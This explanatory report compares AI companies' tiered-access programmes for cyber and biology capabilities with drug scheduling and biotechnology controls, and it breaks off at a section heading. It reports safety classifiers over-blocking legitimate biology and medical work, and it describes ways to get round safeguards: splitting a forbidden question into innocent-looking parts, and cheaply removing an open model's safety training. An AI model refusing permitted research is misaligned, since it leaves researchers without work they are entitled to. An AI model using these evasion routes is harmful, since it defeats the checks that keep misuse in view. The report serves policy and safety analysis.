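# Tiered access to dangerous AI capabilities: safety, fairness and the lessons of drug and biotechnology controls

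## What does it mean to give users different levels of AI capability?

Tiered access means giving users different levels of an AI capability depending on who they are, what they will use it for and what safeguards they accept. AI companies apply it mainly to cybersecurity and biology, where their strongest models can do expert work that can either protect people or hurt them. Any customer can use the general tier, which has the strongest safeguards. A restricted tier offers a stronger model or fewer safeguards, but only to approved users.

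When someone publishes a software flaw, security teams often want a proof of concept, a short program that confirms the flaw is real by exploiting it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the responses to a request for one, for a publicly known flaw in web software. An ordinary user got a warning or a refusal, with an offer of help in detecting and repairing the flaw. A verified defender who sent the same prompt got a working proof of concept and a vulnerable test server to run it on. The defender's version still declined a follow-up request to try the exploit on a live address, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a version for specialists, carried out the test.

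A defender runs the program against their own server before and after installing the repair, to check that the repair stops the attack. An attacker can run the same program against a server that hasn't been repaired, so the program alone doesn't show which use is intended. Vaguer requests have the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", where the only sign of ownership is the word "my", which anyone can type.

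Work of this kind is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, often through the same request. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. Wybitul argues that the harm in the question depends on who is asking and why, which a system that reads only the text has to guess. A biosafety certificate is harder to fake than a story a user tells in the chat.

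Tiered access therefore needs a gatekeeper to decide who gets access. The gatekeeper may be a company, an agency, an institution, a doctor or a supplier. It relies on verification, which means checking a person's or organisation's identity, affiliation and purpose. Banks call this "know your customer", or KYC. Verification can lead to a false approval, which admits a user the gatekeeper should have refused, or a false refusal, which turns away a user it should have admitted.

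### What a tier can vary

Tiers can differ in the model, its safeguards, the permitted uses and the monitoring the user accepts. Each of these can vary independently, so two programmes that both advertise "trusted access" may offer quite different things.

Giving users a different model does not always give them a more capable one. OpenAI trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to be more permissive about security work, and did not expect it to beat the general model on every test. OpenAI also trained the next version, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, to improve its skills. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT‑5.6‑Cyber did better than the general model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, in one test of turning known flaws into working exploits. It did worse in another that graded vulnerability reports, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed ones.

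Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers different levels of capability by changing the safeguards on a single model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. The main safeguard is a safety classifier, an automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. In a process called fallback, a flagged request goes to a less capable model instead of being refused. When it launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and conceded that some flagged requests were harmless. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, so people working in those fields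 encountered fallback more often than the average user. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

Classifiers are separate from the model, so removing them does not undo the model's own training to refuse. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced offensive requests. GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with all safeguards on and 2.0% with the classifiers removed, while the separately trained GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0%. Almost all of the difference on these requests therefore came from using the separately trained model. Removing the classifiers may still be useful for everyday defensive work, which is milder than the test, because OpenAI built the test from requests that its general model tends to refuse anyway.

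Tiers can permit different uses of the same technology. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a scheme for security professionals, allows malware analysis in its lowest tier but allows penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission, only in higher tiers. No tier allows extortion or denial-of-service attacks. By default, approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, and a firm that wants to serve clients has to apply again.

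A company can restrict use further by offering a product built on the model without giving customers direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product that runs the restricted model in the background. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they cannot ask that model for an exploit. Anthropic reasons that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly.

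Access to more capable AI comes with monitoring, though ordinary users may be monitored too. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default of 30 days' data retention for safety monitoring, except for some customers who already had an exemption. The June policy applied the same period to Fable 5. Data retention may matter more than the application form to an organisation that promises its clients confidentiality. Wybitul, who favours verification, acknowledges that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks.

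### Risk tiers and price tiers

Software companies have long used price tiers, selling better versions of a product to customers who pay more. A risk tier instead grants access based on evidence about the user. Anthropic currently offers both. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost the same, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the difference in access comes from the application process. Fast mode is a price tier, since customers pay double for text produced up to 2.5 times as quickly, with the same safeguards. The policy writer Anton Leicht observes that security considerations stop developers from selling their best capabilities to every paying customer, which is the distinguishing feature of a risk tier.

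"Enterprise-only" access mixes the two. The upper tiers of the Cyber Verification Program are open only to organisations on Enterprise or API plans (an API lets a customer's own software call the model). Safety is one reason for this. An Enterprise administrator can limit the capability to one role, which the cheaper Team plan does not allow, and an organisation can attest to background checks and controlled devices. But a subscription is weak evidence that a customer is trustworthy. A trustworthy volunteer who maintains important open-source software and uses the free plan cannot join even the lowest tier without paying.

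Restricting the scanning product to Enterprise customers is harder to justify on grounds of risk. Anthropic offered it to them as a public beta and argued that finished patches are much safer to hand out than direct access. If so, the plan requirement looks more like an ordinary product decision than a safeguard. Scarce computing capacity can also lead to limits that are unrelated to who the users are. Anthropic scheduled Fable 5 to leave its subscription plans after two weeks because it could not predict demand.

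### The alternatives to tiers

A developer could instead release a capability to everyone without controls. The fullest version of this is an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) anyone can download and run. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, grant that open weights allow private use, independent auditing and reproducible research, and reduce dependence on a few companies. But they note that once a copy is downloaded, the developer can no longer monitor its use, revoke access or update the safeguards. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. In biology, much of this open release has already happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study that judged 23% of the highest-performing biological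 AI tools to have high misuse potential, 61.5% of them fully open source. It also cites a study that found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools.

Refusing everyone avoids having to judge users, but it leaves defenders without help and gives no protection against attackers who can find a similar capability elsewhere.

Most companies start with a compromise and release their models with the same safeguards for everyone. Wybitul objects that a single threshold will block vaccine researchers if it is strict, and if it is loose, will let a bad actor get the answer to a forbidden question by splitting it into innocent-looking parts. Verifying users gives the researchers a way past the refusal. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement where the system would have refused anyway, since a legitimate user can still accept the refusal and be no worse off. But it is an improvement only if verification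 stops nearly all the people it should stop.

The argument is weaker for information that models now give freely, because putting it behind a check burdens legitimate users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every pathogen-related question would affect only 0.85% of queries. That is a small share overall, but the rule would affect virologists constantly.

### Structured access and differential access

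The idea predates the current programmes. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers keep their models on their own servers and let people use them remotely. He suggested "tiered access for different types of actors" as one possible control. He cited GPT‑3 as an early example of structured access, since approved users could reach it only through OpenAI's interface.

Structured access mainly aims to prevent harm. A June 2025 framework for "differential access" in cybersecurity adds a second aim, which is to give defenders an advantage over attackers. Under the framework, developers would grade a model's skill in each area of cybersecurity from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the level of a well-resourced state) and use the highest score as its overall grade. The grade would help them choose among three approaches, with no sharp boundaries between them.

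Promote Access suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer opens the system widely, may publish the weights, and may offer subsidies or early access to important defenders. This makes sense if attackers gain little they could not already get, for instance because open models are just as good. It also assumes that a lack of money or expertise is holding defenders back, since permission alone does not help a school with no security staff.

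Manage Access is the approach closest to today's company programmes. In the framework's example, makers of operating systems and major security products get the full model with minimal safeguards, smaller trusted firms and researchers get part of it, and everyone else gets a baseline version. The developer has to be able to tell these groups apart and trust the favoured defenders to guard their accounts, because their access makes them a target for thieves. The benefit also has to reach people who don't have access themselves. A safer operating system protects millions of them, but a bank that secures only itself does much less for others.

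For the highest-risk capabilities, such as a system that would give a criminal group the powers of a state, the framework offers Deny by Default. Only a handful of defenders get access, under close supervision. Others might benefit through a service in which a government or company runs the model to test their systems. This approach relies on the demanding assumption that attackers can neither steal the model nor build an equivalent. If they can, the restriction creates what the framework calls an "offensive overhang", in which attackers have tools that most defenders lack.

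All three approaches assume that the skills an attacker would use are also useful to a defender. This is often true in software, where a vulnerability has to be found before it can be fixed. It is less reliable in biology, because knowing how a pathogen could become more dangerous does not give defenders a vaccine.

### Why compare AI with medicines and biotechnology?

Medicine has the same problem. The same opioid tablet can treat one patient's pain and feed another person's addiction. Governments responded by sorting drugs into classes and having doctors and pharmacists control who gets them. The US drug regulator can also set extra conditions on a risky medicine through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens face their own controls, and companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests.

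Researchers in this field have long drawn the parallel with DNA. Shevlane used synthesis screening to explain structured access, and *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) lists structured access, customer checks and synthesis screening together as promising measures against misuse. The older controls have also run long enough to produce a record of results. That record includes diversion, in which something restricted passes from approved holders or channels to people who were not approved, and substitution, in which people cut off from one source turn to another source or method.

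The comparison has one large flaw, which is that a model's answer can be copied for free. A pill is gone once someone swallows it, and a pathogen needs equipment, storage and skilled handling. Nothing goes missing when an approved user passes on a working exploit, as it would if someone stole a bottle of tablets. Shevlane made the same point about information in general, noting that the person who shares it cannot take it back and that recipients pass it on easily.

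An AI company can monitor how its product is used more closely than a pharmacist, who seldom learns what happened to the tablets. A company that hosts its model can log each request, notice a suspicious pattern across many requests and close the account the same day. It loses this ability if the weights leak, and it can't control what people do with answers they have already received. A tier can therefore control who uses the model much more tightly than how people use its past answers.

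How much this matters depends on the field. Moulange and colleagues note that a digital biological design does no harm until someone turns it into physical material, so DNA suppliers and laboratories have another chance to stop it. A software exploit, by contrast, is usable as soon as the model finishes writing it.

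## How do AI companies decide who gets their restricted capabilities?

In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose who could use its strongest cybersecurity model. By October, anyone with a paid plan could apply for the lowest of three tiers, and OpenAI was running a similar scheme with two tiers. Both companies ask who applicants are, what security work they do and how well they protect their accounts. They differ over how much access to give individuals, and both have been slower to open up access to biology capabilities than to cybersecurity ones.

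### From invitations to applications

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let selected organisations strengthen their cyber defences with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the first to get access, according to Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). The original group had about 50 members, including Google and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic later said it wanted to give the organisations securing the most critical software time to find and fix flaws before similar models reached the public or attackers. This is close to the Manage Access approach described earlier.

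On 2 June Anthropic gave another 150 organisations in 15 countries access to its Mythos model, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, which included companies and nonprofits whose code other programmers build on, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that their sectors included power, water, healthcare and communications, and cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had access. Without the names, outsiders could not judge whether Anthropic had chosen well or tell which similar organisations had missed out.

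A week later Anthropic announced Fable 5, the version for general customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) said the two companies were converging on "selective access", a way to control their most capable cyber models while still selling them. Axios argued that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on which models they can get.

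The US government then took over part of the decision. On 12 June it issued a directive suspending access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and to Fable 5. Two weeks later it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, though it was unclear which ones (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). The permission covered organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 remained suspended (GovCon Wire, *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval*). So for a while some infrastructure operators could use Mythos 5, but ordinary customers could not use Fable 5, even though it had more safeguards. The government later lifted its export controls, and Anthropic prepared to bring Fable 5 back worldwide (Turner, *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences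 Push With Claude Science*).

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic already had a scheme that took applications, the Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, the program in July was free and had a single level of access, but it covered only Opus and Sonnet, two model lines less capable than Mythos. A security team could therefore apply for fewer interruptions on Opus and Sonnet, but had to wait for an invitation to use Mythos.

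In August Anthropic announced that it would bring Mythos into the application scheme. It also planned to keep expanding Glasswing with the US government, for defenders of critically important infrastructure that met strict security requirements. On 6 October it divided the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and included Mythos in all of them.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Approved users in every tier can use the same models, including Mythos 5.2, the newest. The tiers differ in which security requests the safeguards let through. No tier changes the safeguards on biology.

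Defense Access is for everyday protective work, such as responding to a break-in, analysing malware or checking whether a reported flaw is real. Companies can apply, and so can individual researchers, open-source software maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in exchange for rewards. Anthropic sets no default limit on how many people in an organisation can use it.

Red Team Access covers penetration testing, writing exploits and imitating the methods of known attackers. Only organisations can apply, and each can have up to 75 users.

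Specialized Access allows authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques, for up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic's examples of suitable targets are flight operating systems, power grids and the systems that transfer money between banks. Most infrastructure operators are defending their systems and belong in the lowest tier, so running a power grid is not enough to qualify. An applicant must show that it has authority to test such systems and list the activities it cannot carry out under Red Team Access.

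Anthropic enforces the user limits strictly. An organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application, and every administrator counts towards the limit. If a company using the developer console adds a 76th person to Red Team Access, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone.

To apply for Defense Access, an organisation gives its legal name, address and business registration number. An individual shows a passport or other physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Applicants also describe their security work. The identity check is fairly demanding, but the description is self-reported, so this tier relies more on knowing who applicants are than on proof of what they do.

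Red Team Access requires evidence of the work itself, and the list depends on the type of applicant:

- An in-house red team has to document its employer's security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It also names its leader, gives its approximate size and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it supplies professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report.
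- An established testing firm needs only one strong credential in its own name. This could be a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.
- A smaller firm with no such credential must have been in business for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers and show a recent client reference or similar document.
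- A government red team gives the same details about its people and permissions as an in-house team, but does not have to document a wider security programme.

A tester who runs a one-person company can't use the small-firm route, which requires two certified testers, but could still qualify with a recent vulnerability credit in the company's name. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry entry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

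Most of this evidence shows that a team is competent and established, though it is a weaker guide to whether every member is honest. Background checks address honesty more directly, but the organisation carries them out itself and attests to Anthropic that it has done so.

**Protecting the accounts.** Attackers may try to steal approved accounts, so Anthropic also sets conditions on how organisations secure them. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity at sign-in. Organisations must also replace their API keys, the credentials their software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the authentication must be phishing-resistant, so that a fake sign-in page cannot capture it, and long-lived keys will no longer be allowed.

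The upper tiers already require phishing-resistant sign-in, background checks, company email accounts, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network connections. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Organisations attest to these measures, but Anthropic's developer console enforces some of them by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements.

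**Monitoring.** Anthropic requires users in all three tiers to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse. However, organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. By default, the programme also requires that a person can review work flagged by automated safety checks. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support this review, so customers who reach Claude through Bedrock can join only if they have a retention exemption.

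Anthropic is preparing an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage that they control.

Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. A firm that applies for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while it waits. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

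Specialized Access has no target review time, because Anthropic reviews each application in depth "in collaboration with the US government". Anthropic does not explain whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise. This distinction matters most to organisations outside the United States. A European grid operator that wanted this tier would need to undergo a review involving a foreign government, and might have to describe which of its own systems it wants to attack.

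**Serving customers.** A security company that wants to use its access on behalf of customers needs a second approval for each service. It can run a managed service, in which its own staff use Claude and review everything before the customer sees it, or build a defensive product that gives customers results without letting them direct the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can write their own prompts, because those customers would have many of an approved user's abilities without being verified.

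### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI introduced two tiers of its Daybreak programme in August 2026. Daybreak Blue covers much the same work as Anthropic's lowest tier, including malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. At launch, OpenAI said both were open to approved individuals and organisations. It has since closed Red to individual applicants, though a few have access as exceptions.

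The tier determines which models refuse less often, as well as which models a customer can use at all. OpenAI sets out the current arrangement, which works like this:

| Models | Ordinary customers | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna and earlier supported models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.1 Sol, GPT‑6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
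| GPT‑6.2 Astra, GPT‑6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

On the newest models, such as GPT‑6.2 Astra, someone with only Blue faces the same safeguards as any other customer. To benefit from their approval, they have to choose an older model such as GPT‑6 Sol. OpenAI is working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue users. Even on the older models the benefit is limited, because Blue does not remove the model's own training to refuse.

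GPT‑6 Cyber is effectively a third tier inside Red. An organisation needs separate approval for it and can use it only from approved internet addresses. If OpenAI has agreed not to retain the organisation's data, the organisation must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and the user must then turn it on for a request. This is a little inconvenient, but it keeps an approved engineer doing ordinary work under the ordinary safeguards unless they choose otherwise.

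When deciding who gets access, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Because the last criterion concerns benefit to others, two equally trustworthy applicants could get different answers if one maintains software that millions of people use. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and planned work, but OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, does not say which documents would be enough. It also says that buying a contract does not guarantee access.

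OpenAI is more specific about individuals, who must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and pass an identity check. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter set of sign-in rules, and register a physical security key, a small device that proves its owner is present. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because the secret used to sign in must stay on the physical key, where nobody can copy it. OpenAI announced this requirement in August and gave existing users until 1 October to comply. Anyone who later turns off Advanced Account Security can lose their approval and then has to repeat the identity check.

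The programme isn't available in every region. Where it is unavailable, OpenAI can't approve an applicant however good their credentials are.

OpenAI found a technical problem in its identity verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and asked those users to reapply under the current rules, but did not guarantee them access. Applicants who fail verification may be able to retry, but OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn the result or explain the checks behind it.

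Daybreak access is for internal use only. Firms that serve customers need to join the separate Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which lets approved partners use the models in security products, managed services and client work. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* quotes the consultancy Accenture, one of the companies involved.

### The two cyber programmes compared

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
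|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Defense, Red Team, Specialized | Blue, Red |
| Open to individuals | Defense only | Blue only, with a few exceptions |
| What approval changes | Which security requests the safeguards allow, on the same models in every tier | Which models refuse less; Red adds specialist cyber models |
| Identity check | Photo ID and possibly a selfie; business registration for organisations | Identity check for individuals; separate intake for organisations |
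| Evidence of security work | Detailed lists for Red Team; proof of authority and need for Specialized | General questions about capabilities and planned work |
| Account security | Multi-factor sign-in and short-lived keys, with more controls in the upper tiers | Physical security key for individuals; separate onboarding for organisations |
| User limits | No default limit in Defense, 75 in Red Team, 25 in Specialized | Administrators choose the approved users |
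| Data retention | Required unless the organisation has an exemption | Separate from approval, which does not include zero retention |
| Review time | Two days for Defense; two weeks or more for Red Team; no target for Specialized, which involves the US government | No set time |
| Work for clients | Separate approval for each service or product | Separate partner programme |

Anthropic and OpenAI treat the lowest tier differently. Anthropic gives verified individuals its newest model but restricts the kinds of work it will do for them. OpenAI also reserves the most offensive work for organisations, and it relaxes refusals on its newest models only for Red customers. A volunteer who wants the best available help with defensive work would probably get more from Anthropic's arrangement, but OpenAI's is more cautious in case a new model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

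OpenAI puts more weight on protecting individual accounts, which a thief could enter only with both the password and the physical key. Anthropic puts more effort into checking teams that want to do offensive work, and firms can use its published lists to estimate in advance whether they would qualify.

### How an independent bug hunter would apply

A hypothetical security researcher works alone, looking for flaws in companies' products and reporting them under bug bounty schemes. They have a Pro subscription to Claude and an eligible paid plan with OpenAI.

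At Anthropic, an individual applicant signs in to the Verification Portal with the account they plan to use for the work, because approval does not carry over to their other accounts. They choose the Cyber Verification Program, where individuals can apply only for the Defense Access tier. They show their photo ID, describe their work and accept the terms. A link to a public bug bounty profile would help, since Anthropic can check it. They can't edit the application after submitting it, and they should hear back in about two days.

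If Anthropic approves independent bug bounty researchers, their access turns on automatically, and they can ask Claude to help confirm that a suspected flaw is real. On a Pro plan, they have to buy usage credits to use Mythos, but not Opus or Sonnet. Their independent bounty work counts as internal use as long as they follow the bounty scheme's rules, but working for a paying client would need another approval. Data retention may make them uneasy, because their conversations could describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

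They may still be blocked when they try to turn a flaw into a full exploit, because Anthropic lists exploit development under Red Team Access. To get that tier, they would have to apply as a business, move to an Enterprise or API plan, and meet the evidence and security requirements for a testing firm. A recent vulnerability credit would have to be in the firm's name, so one they earned personally might not help.

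At OpenAI, the hunter first checks their eligibility on the programme's web page. Before the identity check, they have to turn on Advanced Account Security and register a suitable physical key, which they may need to buy. They also need a second secure way to sign in. They can't continue if they live in a region that the programme doesn't cover.

Otherwise they verify their identity and wait for a decision, which OpenAI doesn't promise by any set date. After approval they open Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, switch on Daybreak and choose GPT‑6 Sol. If they choose GPT‑6.2 Astra instead, they get the standard safeguards. They can test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. The rules of a bounty scheme should list the systems it permits them to test.

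If the hunter loses their key, they can sign in with another registered one. If they can't sign in at all, they need a saved recovery key and have to wait 48 hours. If they lose every sign-in method and every recovery key, they could lose the account permanently, because support staff cannot bypass the security settings.

So neither company gives this person the access it gives a professional red team. The person may be just as skilled, but has no employer to carry out background checks, control their devices or answer for what they do.

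### What ordinary customers get

General-tier users can still do a lot of security work. Anthropic says they do not need verification to review code, patch known problems or sort through security alerts. Its cyber safeguards block prohibited uses for everyone. They also block high-risk dual-use work by default, but Anthropic may allow it for verified professionals.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a less capable model usually answers instead. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy for life-science companies, describes how this worked in September 2026. Flagged requests about biology, chemistry and life sciences went to Opus 5, and those for offensive cyber techniques went to the older Opus 4.8. The user saw a notice that the model had changed, and a label on the answer showed which model had written it. The conversation then stayed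 with Opus until the user switched back.

Users could turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request paused the conversation. This was useful for researchers, who need to know that all their results came from the same model. The classifiers also scanned connected files, search results and the model's stored memory of the user, so a passage in somebody else's document could trigger a switch even if the user's question was harmless.

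When a developer's program calls the model directly, it receives a refusal as a normal response with a marker, not as an error message. A program that doesn't check for the marker could treat a refusal as a completed task. Developers can choose to have the system retry the request automatically on the fallback model.

Falling back to a weaker model is less disruptive for the user than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, often a good one. It depends on the weaker model being safe enough to answer questions that the stronger one should not. An attacker can learn from the notice and label which requests triggered the classifier, though a refusal would reveal the same thing.

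To reduce unnecessary fallbacks, Anthropic released an update in August 2026 that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fallbacks of all kinds fell by about 67% on Claude.ai, the chat service, but by only 7% on the developer platform, perhaps because developers ask fewer of the everyday medical questions that the old classifier caught by mistake. Fable still fell back when asked about dual-use topics, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. According to IntuitionLabs, the safeguards refused 94.2% of the hazardous prompts in a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

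Classifiers still apply to vetted users. Mythos 5.1 ran classifiers for the same categories of harm as Fable but with a different threshold, and Anthropic warns people in the Cyber Verification Program that they may still be blocked from doing work their tier allows. OpenAI's safeguards can block a flagged cyber request, slow it down or send it to a fallback model, and some of these checks still apply in Daybreak Red.

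At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Ordinary customers keep Fable 5.2, but the pause could widen the gap between the tiers. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos together in September and again in November. If it now gives a newer model to vetted users first, the general tier will fall behind in capability as well as in permissions, as it did when only Glasswing members could use Mythos Preview. Approval would then be more valuable to defenders and to anyone hoping to get it dishonestly.

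### Access for biologists

Biologists have had fewer ways to get access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus-class models in late August 2026 because Fable's safeguards blocked professional biology questions. Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in a programme that would give scientists access to Mythos. At the time, it advised against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development.

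The Life Sciences Verification Program reduces these biology safeguards for advanced researchers. In September it was an invite-only trial, at a similar stage to Glasswing in its first months. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 in November, it said organisations in biomedical research could apply for access to the model.

Anthropic had not published detailed eligibility criteria for biologists by September. IntuitionLabs attributes this to a general worry in the field that publishing material about AI and biological threats can help people who want to cause harm. That is a good reason to withhold exactly which questions the classifiers block, but a weaker reason to withhold who can apply, since telling researchers that they need a biosafety committee or an institutional email address would reveal nothing about pathogens. Anthropic publishes such criteria for penetration testers, who also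 do dangerous work.

A scientist can pass one of Anthropic's checks and still not get these capabilities. Anthropic also offers a team plan for scientists, for which it verifies that the applicant is a principal investigator, the head of a research group, or the equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution. A separate scheme gives projects up to $50,000 in credits. In the terms used earlier, these are price tiers with an identity check. Both make Claude cheaper to use, but neither removed the biology safeguards, so in August a virologist who qualified for the team plan would still have been using Opus for virology.

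OpenAI, which also makes a life-sciences model called GPT‑Rosalind, gives approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics through its *Life science research special access program*. Some blocks stay in place. To apply, an institution must have a service agreement with OpenAI, which then reviews its biosafety and security controls and what it wants to do. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause a lot of friction for some researchers doing beneficial work.

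This programme has no equivalent of the bug hunter's route into Daybreak Blue, so a biologist cannot join unless they belong to an institution that has an agreement with OpenAI. A practical reason to approve institutions instead of people is that most biology needs a laboratory, whereas a bug hunter can do the whole job on a laptop. A gatekeeper can inspect the laboratory's safety procedures, locked freezers and staff training.

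## How do drug and biotechnology rules sort people into levels of access?

Under the Federal Select Agent Program, US officials inspect laboratories before letting scientists keep anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus. The program is one of four older systems that resemble the AI companies' access tiers. The other three control addictive drugs, individual medicines with unusually serious side effects, and DNA made to order. The four systems apply their checks at different points. For example, drug law requires a license for every business and professional who handles a tablet on its way to a patient, while a DNA seller examines each order as it arrives.

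### How a drug gets its schedule

The Controlled Substances Act, which Congress passed in 1970, divides drugs with a potential for abuse into five classes, called schedules. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) usually decides where a drug belongs, based on how likely people are to abuse it, whether it has an accepted medical use in the United States and how dependent on it users may become.

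| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use in the US | Dependence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None, and no accepted safety even under medical supervision | No separate test | Heroin, LSD |
| II | High | Yes, sometimes with severe restrictions | May be severe | Oxycodone, fentanyl |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine, anabolic steroids |
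| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited compared with III | Diazepam, tramadol |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited compared with IV | Pregabalin, some cough medicines containing codeine |

The U.S. Code's *Schedules of controlled substances* requires the DEA to make all the findings for a schedule before placing a drug in it. The main exception is for drugs that a treaty obliges the United States to control.

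Heroin and oxycodone are both opioids with a high potential for abuse. The United States puts oxycodone, which American doctors prescribe for pain, in Schedule II and heroin, which they don't prescribe, in Schedule I. British hospitals give patients heroin under the name diamorphine, so a drug's schedule depends on national medical practice as well as chemistry.

A drug with only a modest potential for abuse and no accepted medical use doesn't fit the description of any of the five schedules. Schedules II to V all require a medical use, and the DEA has treated the lack of one as a reason to keep a drug in Schedule I. So Schedule I can hold very dangerous drugs alongside drugs that nobody has yet shown to be useful. An AI company would have the same problem if it made access depend on proven benefits, because defenders and scientists often can't show that a capability is useful until they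 have used it.

The DEA asks the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation before adding or moving a drug. HHS's scientific conclusions are binding on the DEA, which can't control a drug through this process if HHS recommends against it. The U.S. Code (2024) lists eight factors for the agencies to weigh, including the risk to public health and whether the substance is an ingredient for making an already controlled drug.

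The DEA then publishes a proposal and takes public comments. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes quicker routes in *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2021). The DEA can temporarily control a substance that poses an imminent hazard to public safety, and Congress can schedule a drug itself by passing a law. An AI company can change what its classifiers block much faster than the DEA can normally reschedule a drug. But the DEA's slower process lets drug makers, doctors and patients read the reasons and object before the rule takes effect.

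### The closed distribution system

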